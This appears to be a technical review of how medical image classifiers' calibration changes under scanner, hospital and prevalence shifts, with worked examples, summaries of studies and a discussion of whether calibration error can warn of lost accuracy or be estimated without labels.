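The row for rotation and shift is weak evidence about cropping, because about 90% of the cases in that category are rotations. The artefacts, which reduce accuracy the most, occur only in CT, MRI and microscope images in this benchmark, whereas brightness changes occur in all seven kinds of imaging. Part of the difference between 5.4 and 2.0 points may therefore come from the images and their accompanying questions.

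## What do a new scanner, hospital or patient group do to calibration?

Moving a classifier to a new scanner or hospital usually raises its calibration error. Artificial corruptions are a poor guide to the size of the increase, because a corruption such as blurring changes one property of the image, while a new hospital may have a different scanner, different staining chemicals, older patients and a smaller share of diseased patients all at once.

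### Blood cells from other laboratories

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 ready-made encoders on photographs of white blood cells. Without changing the encoders, they trained a logistic regression on each one's features to recognise five cell types. The training images came from a collection of 10,298, of which they kept 30% for testing. They then applied the classifiers to three other public collections from different laboratories and microscopes. One, Raabin, consists of pictures taken through the microscope with a smartphone.

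The average ECE was 0.004 on the source images and 0.348 on the other collections, where the classifiers were confidently wrong. The macro-F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false calls and weights rare and common cell types equally, also fell, from at least 0.98 to between 0.25 and 0.70. All 15 encoders had their lowest macro-F1 on the smartphone pictures, and 13 also had their highest ECE there.

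The source figure probably makes calibration look better than it was. The datasets did not consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva split the images at random, and cells from the same patient could be in both the training and the test set. Still, a somewhat worse source figure would not account for a rise of 0.34.

Fitting the temperature on the source images barely helped, leaving the ECE on the new collections at 0.315. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the source images, so the best temperature was about 1, which leaves predictions almost unchanged. Fitting the temperature with labels from the new collections reduced the ECE to 0.070. Most of the new error was therefore general overconfidence that a single temperature could correct, though not one fitted on the source images.

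The largest change Sharma and Tapadiva could measure was in the average value of each feature. This adds a constant to each cell type's logit, whatever cell the image shows, so the classifier becomes more likely to predict some types and less likely to predict others. With the DinoBloom-B encoder, the classifier recognised only 16% of the lymphocytes in one collection and labelled 57% as neutrophils. With the DINOv2-B encoder, it recognised 82% of the lymphocytes.

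Artificially changing the stain colour did not reproduce this failure. DinoBloom's features hardly changed, so a developer who had tested it only this way would have expected it to work on images from a new laboratory. The failure occurred even though DinoBloom's developers had trained the encoder on images from all three of the other collections.

The four collections differ in stain, preparation and laboratory as well as microscope, so the rise in ECE cannot be attributed to the scanner alone.

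### What calibration methods gain and lose

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight classification tasks to compare calibration methods. Four tasks were medical, and the other four used photographs of everyday objects, pictures from wildlife cameras, and drawings.

| Task | Source data | Shifted data | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms, four classes | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and a second image type from the source scanner | Scanner |
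| Normal or diseased chest radiograph | CheXpert | 25,000 images from MIMIC-CXR | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | EyePACS (United States) | Messidor (France), APTOS (India) | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| Tumour in lymph node slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | Staining |

Some of the methods change the training. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values such as 0.975 and 0.025, and entropy regularisation adds a penalty for very confident predictions. For models trained from scratch, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, provided the probabilities were not corrected afterwards. After a correction such as temperature scaling, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

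Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under shift on all the datasets by adding photographs of surface textures, unrelated to mammograms or retinas, to the calibration data. They added about one texture photograph for every ten calibration images and assigned each one an equal probability for every class. They then fitted temperature scaling and the other corrections as usual. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

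The gain came with worse calibration on the source data for five of the eight datasets, including the chest radiographs, the retinal images and the lymph node slides. With temperature scaling, this happens because low confidence scores better on the texture photographs, so the fitted temperature goes up and the classifier becomes less confident on every image. The invented figures below illustrate the effect.

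| | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary temperature | Confidence, temperature with textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mild shift | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Strong shift | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

On source data, the cautious version is underconfident by 0.05, while the ordinary version is perfectly calibrated. Under the strong shift, the cautious version has a calibration gap of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary one. The better choice therefore depends on how large the shift will be, which a developer has to guess.

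Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off when they averaged the predictions of three models. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while applying it to the average often gave lower ECE on source data. This is probably because averaging models that disagree lowers the confidence, and a temperature fitted afterwards reverses that reduction. Combining textures with averaging often made calibration worse, even on the shifted data.

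Models that started from a foundation model (a network already trained on a very large collection of images) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of which correction followed. They still benefited from the texture photographs. Starting from a foundation model therefore seems to reduce the problem but not remove it, and the remaining miscalibration can be large, as it was in the blood-cell classifiers, which also used such models.

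### Does the best method on source data stay the best?

A developer normally has only source data, so would like to pick the calibration method that does best on it. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether that method still does best on another dataset. They used eight kinds of vision-language model, networks that learn to match images with text. For each model, they ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the source images and again on external images. Besides the source dataset, they tested the retinal models on three others, the chest radiograph models on one and the pathology models on two.

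Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Seven methods form 21 pairs, and each pair is either in the same order in both rankings or in reverse order. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{21}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. Over 30 comparisons, the mean was −0.06 and the median was −0.048, or $-1/21$. In a typical comparison, the source ranking ordered 10 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly, which is about what chance would produce.

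Sharifdeen and colleagues also report that none of the 30 correlations was significantly positive. This is weaker evidence than the near-zero average, because with only seven methods, a tau passes the usual two-sided test only if at least 18 of the 21 pairs are in the same order. However, 24 of the 30 comparisons concern retinal images, and some methods differed so little on source data (an ECE of 4.44% against 4.45% in one case) that their order there was practically noise. The rankings also held up better on several of the retinal and pathology datasets under a different calibration measure, which puts equal numbers of images in each bin.

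The absolute errors are less ambiguous. For the eight retinal models without any added calibration method, average ECE was 0.045 on images from the same dataset as the training images and 0.186 on external images. Accuracy fell from 67% to 47%.

These results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because *MVC-Bench* includes no method that uses unrelated images. But they do mean that a table of ECEs from the developer's own hospital is little help in choosing a method for use elsewhere.

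### Overconfident or underconfident?

In older studies, networks were overconfident on source data and became more so under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some recent networks are instead underconfident on source data. On ImageNet, the standard set of everyday photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

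The underconfidence helped under shift. On a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by the same procedure as the first, the ECE of three recent networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Accuracy fell faster than confidence in both groups, but the recent networks had started out underconfident, so this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

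Temperature scaling raised the recent networks' confidence to match their accuracy on source images, so they no longer had any underconfidence to offset the fall in accuracy when the images got worse. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption.

The robustness seen on everyday photographs did not hold in a test on medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four networks, including two of the recent ones, on breast ultrasound, chest radiographs, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose together with the error rate for all four networks. They suggest that the robustness on everyday photographs came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar pictures, which are seldom available for medical tasks. The test used artificial corruptions on a single medical dataset, so it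 can't establish how a new hospital would affect calibration.

Evidence from real shifts mostly points towards overconfidence. The blood-cell classifiers were clearly overconfident outside their source collection. Many of the models in *MVC-Bench* were underconfident on source data, but their average ECE on the source retinal images was 0.045, so accuracy could exceed confidence by at most 0.045 on average. That is much smaller than the 0.20 drop in accuracy after the shift.

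### When the disease becomes rarer

The effect of a pure prevalence shift can be calculated, but the effect of a new scanner has to be measured. Suppose a classifier is calibrated for a specialist clinic where 38% of patients have a disease, and is then adopted by a screening programme where 10% have it. A patient in the screening programme gets a score of 0.60.

Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 380 are diseased and 620 are healthy. Suppose 57 of the diseased (15%) and 38 of the healthy (about 6%) have images that score 0.60. The score is right, because 57 of these 95 patients are diseased, which is 0.60. Of 1,000 patients in the screening programme, 100 are diseased and 900 are healthy. If diseased and healthy images look the same as before, the same percentages give 15 diseased and 55 healthy patients with a score of 0.60. The probability of disease at this score is now 15 out of 70, or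 about 0.21.

The general rule uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If $p$ is the old probability, $\pi$ the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, the old odds are $0.60/0.40 = 1.5$ and the last factor is $0.111/0.613 = 0.181$. Multiplying them gives new odds of 0.272, which is again a probability of 0.21.

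| Score from the clinic | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability in the screening programme | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The patient's image and everyone's place in the ranking are unchanged. Multiplying the odds by 0.181 subtracts 1.71 from every logit, which temperature scaling cannot do. Without the correction, a programme that acted on every score of 0.20 or more would call back patients whose real risk is 4%.

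A fall in prevalence also makes the classifier overconfident when it predicts disease and underconfident when it predicts health. For example, a patient with a score of 0.20 has a 0.96 probability of being healthy, rather than the 0.80 the score implies. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the confidence gap.

The rule works only if the old prevalence is that of the data used to calibrate the classifier, which can differ from the prevalence in its training data if the developers balanced the classes. The disease must also look the same in both places. A specialist clinic probably sees more advanced disease than a screening programme does, and the real probability at a given score would then differ from 0.21.

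### One histogram, two causes

A monitor can count how many patients receive each score, but different events can produce the same counts. For example, a simplified classifier gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.10, and is calibrated on 1,000 patients, 38% of whom have the disease. At one hospital, prevalence then falls to 10%. At another, the patients stay the same, but a new scanner blurs the images, and half of the patients who would have scored 0.80 now score 0.10. Both changes roughly halve the share of patients who score 0.80.

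| | Patients at 0.80 | Of these, diseased | Patients at 0.10 | Of these, diseased | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 0.86 |
| Rarer disease | 200 | 84 (42%) | 800 | 16 (2%) | 0.87 |
| New scanner | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 220 (28%) | 0.74 |

Both hospitals have the same histogram of scores, with 200 high and 800 low, and the same mean confidence of 0.88. The ECE, which can only be computed with the diagnoses, is the same too, at 0.14. But the low scores are too high at the hospital where the disease became rarer and much too low at the one with the new scanner.

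A hospital that assumed a prevalence shift could try to work out the new prevalence from the histogram. On the original data, 84.2% of diseased patients and 12.9% of healthy ones scored 0.80. If only the prevalence $\pi'$ has changed, the share of high scores should be

$$0.842\,\pi' + 0.129\,(1-\pi') = 0.20$$

and so $\pi'$ is about 0.10. With rarer disease this is correct, and the odds correction turns the two scores into 0.42 and 0.02, exactly as it should. With the new scanner the calculation also gives 10%, although 38% of the patients are still diseased. The correction would then tell 800 patients that their risk is 2% when it is really 28%.

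After the scanner change, the hospital would have to repair the images or features, or refit the probabilities using confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner. Refitting could correct the low scores to 0.28, but it could not identify which of the 800 patients are ill, because the blurred images no longer separate ill patients from healthy ones. To choose between the remedies, a hospital needs evidence beyond the scores, and some methods analyse the images for it.

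The blood-cell experiments show that a correction can lower performance when it doesn't fit the shift. Sharma and Tapadiva resampled each of the three external collections to six mixtures of cell types, making 18 test cases. Every case involved a new laboratory, and most also had unequal numbers of each cell type. A standard correction for prevalence shift, which estimates the new class proportions from the classifier's predictions, lowered macro-F1 in all 18 cases, by 0.035 on average. Some of that loss may come from the choice of measure, because macro-F1 weights rare and common cell types equally, while the correction favours common ones. But the estimated proportions were also unreliable, because they relied on error rates from the source laboratory.

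Correcting for a change of scanner also did damage when the mix of cell types was uneven. Shifting and rescaling the features to match the average and spread of the new images helped when the cell types were evenly mixed, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 and 0.08 when neutrophils made up 62% and 80% of the cells, respectively. The average feature values then reflected the many neutrophils as well as the new microscope, and the adjustment removed both effects. A variant that first sorted the cells by predicted type and gave each type equal weight raised the average macro-F1 in all 18 cases.

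## Does calibration error rise before accuracy falls?

Calibration error can rise before or after accuracy falls, and the evidence that it generally rises first is weak. If it always rose first, a hospital could use it as an early warning and step in before the classifier made more mistakes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports that calibration often drifted before discrimination in four clinical AI systems followed after deployment. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes worsening calibration as an early warning of lost accuracy in language models, but neither study tested an image classifier.

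### What "before" can mean

"Before" can mean earlier in time, at a milder severity, or detectable with fewer labelled cases. Testing which change comes earlier in time requires measuring the same classifier's calibration error and accuracy month after month. Researchers can test severity without tracking a classifier over time, by corrupting images by increasing amounts and noting where each measure starts to change. With detectability, both measures may have changed already, but it takes fewer labelled cases to distinguish one change from chance.

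The answer can depend on whether "before" refers to when each measure changes, when a hospital can detect the change, or how degraded the images are. If a software update degrades every image from Monday morning, calibration and accuracy both change on Monday, but the hospital might need 200 confirmed diagnoses to notice one change and 2,000 to notice the other. If calibration fails at a milder blur than accuracy does, it gives early warning only when blur builds up slowly, as on a lens that gathers dirt, and not when a part breaks overnight and the blur is severe from the start.

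In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) examined the separate question of whether calibration on the original data predicts which of many models will generalise worst to corrupted images. They found that the usefulness of such predictors depends strongly on the setting.

### Stable AUROC does not mean stable accuracy

Many reports that a model's performance held while its calibration drifted use AUROC to measure performance. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used it because neither the incidence of the disease nor the choice of threshold affects it, which is a sensible reason when comparing years or hospitals. But it also means that a pure change in prevalence, or a uniform shift of the logits, will harm calibration without changing AUROC, so calibration will appear to fail first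 because of the choice of metric.

Unlike AUROC, accuracy can fall when every logit shifts by the same amount. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and the logits of diseased and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width. A calibrated classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 then has an accuracy of 0.82. If new software lowers every logit by 1, the AUROC is still 0.90, but accuracy falls to 0.78 and the classifier misses 36% of diseased patients instead of 18%. Reporting only that discrimination was stable and calibration worsened would be correct, but would leave out this increase in missed diagnoses.

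*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* gives a real case of good ranking with bad probabilities. Its model predicts which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. On patients from elsewhere the AUROC was close to 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 that the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.304. The slope comes from fitting the real outcomes to the model's logits $z$:

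$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,z$$

A calibrated model has a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too spread out. With a slope of 0.304, two patients whose predicted logits differ by 1 have true logits that differ by only about 0.3.

### What the arithmetic allows

The confidence gap $g$ is mean confidence $\bar c$ minus accuracy $a$, so any change in it is

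$$\Delta g = \Delta \bar c - \Delta a$$

This equation already contains every possible order. The table uses changes of 0.05 for illustration.

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | What shows without diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.05 | Steady | Falls by 0.05 | Lower confidence |
| Rises by 0.05 | Steady | Rises by 0.05 | Higher confidence |
| Steady | Falls by 0.05 | Rises by 0.05 | Nothing |
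| Falls by 0.05 | Falls by 0.05 | Unchanged | Lower confidence |
| Rises by 0.05 | Falls by 0.05 | Rises by 0.10 | Higher confidence |

While accuracy is steady, the gap between average confidence and accuracy can change only if confidence changes, and a hospital can detect that without confirmed diagnoses. But if confidence falls by 0.05, the hospital can't tell from this alone whether accuracy has held steady or has also fallen by 0.05, in which case calibration, as measured by the gap, hasn't worsened.

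If confidence stays steady while accuracy falls, the gap between them widens by exactly the amount of accuracy lost. Calibration and accuracy therefore degrade together, and monitoring confidence scores detects neither change.

An invented blur series combines several of these cases.

| Blur | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
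| Moderate | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Severe | 0.75 | 0.84 | +0.09 |

Mild blur lowers confidence without changing the predicted classes. With more blur, confidence falls further on some images but rises on others because they begin to look healthy, so average confidence stays at 0.84 while errors increase.

In this series, calibration changes before accuracy does, at mild blur. At moderate blur, accuracy starts to fall and calibration appears to recover. A hospital that measured the calibration gap only at moderate blur would find none, even though six more patients in every hundred were misclassified. A monitor that tracked mean confidence would react to mild blur, which did not reduce accuracy, and then show no further change while accuracy fell by 15 points.

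The ECE can also change while mean confidence and accuracy stay the same. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on half of its images and 0.75 on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. After technicians change how they crop the images, the confidences stay the same but accuracy is 0.85 on both halves. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are still 0.85, but the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.10. Calibration has degraded with no loss of overall accuracy, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicates which of its answers are doubtful.

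### Evidence from models followed over time

The seven kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues cite come from *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017). Davis and colleagues built the models on admissions to United States veterans' hospitals in 2003, and every model came to overpredict the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the AUROC stayed around 0.75 and the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

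The falling incidence alone would explain much of this. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 7.7% would overestimate the new risk by about a quarter, with no change in AUROC. Accuracy would probably have risen. When an event is this rare, few patients get a predicted probability above 0.5, and a model that predicts "no injury" for everyone is right 92.3% of the time at the old incidence and 93.8% at the new one.

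This is good evidence that predicted probabilities can become less accurate while a model still ranks patients well, but poor evidence that calibration error gives early warning, because discrimination didn't fall during the nine years. The drift also depended on the type of model. Overprediction grew in the regression models, but it stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to deaths within 30 days of admission. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports the same broad pattern and links the growing overprediction to falling event rates.

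EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery model, drifted further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of death of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the actual death rate had fallen to 2.8%. A hospital without the death records would have seen only the rising predictions, and might reasonably have concluded that its patients were getting sicker.

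Kopanitsa's study is more recent and closer to everyday use. The four systems ran in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without retraining or threshold changes. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
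| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome, from CT and MRI measurements | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The ward and sepsis systems best fit the claim that calibration error rises before accuracy falls. Their calibration slopes dropped in the first six months, when AUROC had hardly changed, and Kopanitsa's monthly curves also show calibration worsening first. The imaging system is the exception, and it is also the closest of the four to an image classifier. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included 1. It works from measurements that other software takes from the scans, along with some patient data, rather than from the scans themselves.

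Comparing the sizes of the two changes also doesn't show which came first. Averaged over the four systems, the slope fell by 0.11 in the first six months and AUROC by 0.02. Kopanitsa infers from this that calibration changed earlier, but both confidence intervals exclude zero, so both measures had changed within the same six months. When Kopanitsa shortened the period to three months, the falls were 0.08 and 0.01, and the interval for AUROC just reached zero.

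A large drop in slope beside a small drop in AUROC does not, on its own, show that one came first, because a single cause can produce both at once. If the same two bell curves of logits start with an AUROC of 0.82 and a slope of 1, and missing inputs push them 12% closer together without changing their width, the slope falls to 0.88 and AUROC to 0.79. The ward system's AUROC fell only to 0.81, so some of its calibration loss needs another explanation.

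Missing inputs are a likely cause. In the ward and sepsis systems, recent vital signs and pending laboratory results were increasingly missing when the model ran, and the slope fell as this got worse. The slope was only weakly linked to patient demographics. A classifier that receives one complete radiograph is much less exposed to this kind of failure.

Kopanitsa also raises the possibility that using a system alters the outcomes. If the ward team treats patients with high scores early, fewer of them deteriorate and their scores then look too high, so effective warnings could lower the slope.

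Du and colleagues repeatedly retrained Pythia language models on a mixture in which 30% of the examples came from the previous round's model, and tested them on school mathematics problems. In the first round, ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy went from 24.1% to 23.8%, a difference well within chance. Accuracy did not clearly fall until the second round, when it dropped to 21.3%.

The paper contradicts itself. Elsewhere it reports an accuracy of 19.3%, a statistically significant fall, for what appears to be the same model, task, mixture and round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell by 4.8 points in the same round that ECE rose by 0.06. If confidence stayed the same, that drop would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.048, which is most of the reported rise in ECE.

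Du and colleagues also report that a rise in ECE of at least 50% predicted a significant loss of accuracy in the following round with 91% precision (the share of warnings followed by a loss) and 87% recall (the share of losses preceded by a warning). They say they checked this across all their experiments, but only about 60 of some 300 training runs went past the first round, so most had no following round to predict. Even a well-supported result would not carry over directly to a hospital, where the images change and the classifier stays the same, because these experiments retrained the model and kept the questions the same.

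### Which change needs fewer cases?

For the confidence gap, calibration has no built-in advantage over accuracy. With $n$ labelled images, the standard error of accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

or 0.015 for 400 images at an accuracy of 0.90. A hospital can compute mean confidence from thousands of unlabelled images, so that average is known almost exactly. Nearly all the uncertainty in the gap therefore comes from the accuracy. If confidence hasn't moved, testing for a change in the gap and testing for a change in accuracy are the same test, and need the same number of diagnoses.

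If confidence has changed, the fall in accuracy and the rise in the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ in size, and whichever is larger is easier to detect. In the invented series, accuracy falls by 0.15 between no blur and severe blur, while the gap rises by 0.08. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change, so detecting the fall in accuracy would take less than a third as many cases as detecting the rise in the gap. At mild blur, only the gap has changed. ECE usually needs more cases than the gap because each bin adds sampling error.

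Measures of disease probability can behave differently. Slope and AUROC can be roughly compared by dividing the change in each over the first six months by its standard error, estimated from Kopanitsa's published confidence intervals. A result above about 2 would rarely occur by chance.

| System | Change in slope, in standard errors | Change in AUROC, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 3.5 | 1.1 |
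| Sepsis | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Adverse outcome, from CT and MRI measurements | 1.7 | 2.1 |

These figures are approximate because Kopanitsa rounds AUROC to two decimals, so a reported change of 0.01 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. They suggest that the slope was more sensitive than AUROC in the three systems that work from patient records. For the imaging system, the two measures are too close to tell which was more sensitive. This is probably the best evidence for any version of the claim, but it concerns AUROC, not accuracy.

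A hospital that wants to catch calibration changes with few cases can test after every diagnosis instead of once a month. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) does this with a CUSUM chart, a running total of evidence. In the usual form of such a chart, the total $S_t$ after case $t$ is

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{P_{\text{off}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{ok}}(y_t)}\right)$$

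where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability of the observed outcome if the classifier is calibrated and $P_{\text{off}}$ its probability under a particular miscalibration that the hospital wants to catch. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

Suppose the hospital wants to know if the real odds of disease have dropped to half the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.90 has predicted odds of 9. Halving those gives odds of 4.5, or a probability of 0.82. If this patient turns out to be healthy, the total rises by $\log(0.18/0.10)$, or about 0.6. If the patient is diseased, it falls by about 0.1. A run of healthy patients with high scores soon triggers the alarm.

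In a test on small photographs of everyday objects, the chart gave no signal until pictures of a subtype missing from the training data began to appear. According to the paper, the alarm would probably take longer if such pictures appeared only occasionally. The chart needs the true outcome of each case, so it is not label-free. But running an accuracy chart beside it, on the same cases and with the same false-alarm rate, would show directly which kind of failure appears first.

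### Evidence from images that get steadily worse

The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) trained a simple final layer on each of 16 ready-made encoders and tested them on four collections of these images. They added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was typically below 0.04.

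| Corruption | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 | ECE at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.34 | 0.15 | Above 0.2 for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 | Above 0.6 for 7 of 16 encoders |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 | Below 0.2 for 13 of 16 encoders |

The corruptions that harmed accuracy most also harmed calibration most, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the two deteriorate together under cloud and noise. For almost every encoder, confidence exceeded accuracy, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption because confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy.

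Under motion blur, one encoder still had an ECE of 0.04 at level 3, about the same as the typical figure for clean images. If its accuracy fell by close to the average drop of 18 points, its confidence must have fallen by nearly as much. Accuracy would then have degraded well before calibration.

However, these corruption levels are severe. Noise at level 3 already cuts accuracy to 0.15, which a hospital would notice without a calibration monitor. Calibration error could still rise before accuracy falls at much milder levels. But the results rule out a range, consistent across corruptions and encoders, in which calibration has clearly failed and accuracy is still intact.

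To investigate why confidence stays high, Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far corruption moved each image's features and whether confidence fell as the features moved. The relation was weak for encoders trained on everyday photographs (a rank correlation of about −0.17) and almost absent for those trained on satellite or aerial images (−0.07). The features of these specialised encoders changed less overall, but lost as much of the information needed for the task. About 14% of their predictions were wrong with confidence above 0.9 despite a large movement of the features, compared with 6% for the other encoders. Lehmann and colleagues offer the weak link between feature movement and confidence only as a hypothesis for why confidence stays high, because the evidence is correlational. It fits the row in the arithmetic where confidence is steady and accuracy falls, which is the worst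 case for a hospital without diagnoses to check against.

There is less evidence on medical images, but it supports the same conclusion. ECE and the error rate rose together on the corrupted skin photographs of Hekler and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between loss of discrimination and loss of calibration. That correlation is across encoders and datasets, so it can't show which measure changes at the milder severity for any one encoder or dataset. Corruption also sometimes lowers ECE, so accuracy can get worse while calibration improves.

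### A proper test on medical images

A severity test would corrupt images that have independent diagnoses, each at perhaps twenty closely spaced strengths, starting below what a radiologist would notice. Using the same images at every strength removes much of the noise. With 2,000 images, if 10% of the classifications change from right to wrong or wrong to right between two strengths, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points.

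At each strength, the researchers would report accuracy, AUROC, mean confidence, the confidence gap and ECE, using the same ECE bins throughout. They would also need to check the disease probabilities separately for each finding, since blur can hide a pneumothorax but leave an enlarged heart visible.

Researchers should choose in advance how much change counts as degradation. Accuracy and the calibration gap are measured in the same unit, so one tolerance can apply to both. With a tolerance of 0.03, calibration in the blur series fails at mild blur, passes at moderate blur and fails again at severe blur, while accuracy fails from moderate blur onwards. Researchers need to publish the whole curve, because a table listing only the first failure of each measure would hide calibration's false recovery at moderate blur. Statistical significance is a worse criterion than a fixed tolerance, because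 the measure that is estimated more precisely will tend to "fail" first.

The test also needs both underconfident and overconfident classifiers. If blur doesn't change their confidence, an underconfident classifier will at first look better calibrated as it loses accuracy, while an overconfident one will get worse in calibration and accuracy at the same time.

None of this would show whether calibration error rises before accuracy falls. To find out, researchers would need dated images from before and after a real change, such as a software update or the slow failure of a detector, and would have to measure accuracy and calibration over the same weeks. They would also need diagnoses from a random sample of patients, because otherwise a change in which patients doctors choose to test could by itself shift the measured calibration.

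## Under what assumptions can calibration error be estimated without labels?

Estimating calibration error from unlabelled images requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier on identical sets of 1,000 radiographs. The classifier returns the same probabilities at both, with a mean confidence of 0.85. If 850 predictions are correct at the first hospital and 700 at the second, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is zero at the first and 0.15 at the second. Identical images can have different diagnoses because, for example, a faint shadow at the top of a lung may be an old scar in one town and active tuberculosis in another.

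Any program that uses only the images and the classifier's outputs gets the same input from both hospitals, so it gives the same answer for both. An accuracy estimate of 0.85 is correct for the first hospital but 0.15 too high for the second. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.775, which is off by 0.075 for each. Collecting more images would not help if those were also identical at both hospitals.

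Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target images can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible value for $P_t(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each diagnosis given each target image. This holds even with complete knowledge of the labelled source data and of the distribution of target images, which is far more than any hospital has. The same condition applies to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because the classifier's outputs give mean confidence without labels. A hospital that knew $P_t(Y \mid X)$ could build the best possible classifier from it, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that classifier.

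Given the same unlabelled data, covariate shift and prevalence shift each allow only one $P_t(Y \mid X)$, but the two are different. The earlier classifier gives every patient a score of 0.80 or 0.10, and the share of patients scoring 0.80 falls from 40% in the source data to 20% in the target data. If there are just two kinds of image, one for each score, then under covariate shift each kind keeps its old chance of disease, 80% or 10%, and the classifier stays perfectly calibrated. Under prevalence shift, those chances fall to 42% and 2%, and the ECE is 0.14.

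Garg and colleagues give a smoother version, in which the measurements of healthy and diseased patients follow two bell curves and the target data mix the same curves in new proportions. They show that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. A change in prevalence would naturally produce such data, while a covariate shift would do so only by coincidence, so most people would reasonably guess that prevalence had changed. That guess relies on knowing which changes are common in hospitals, which the images don't show.

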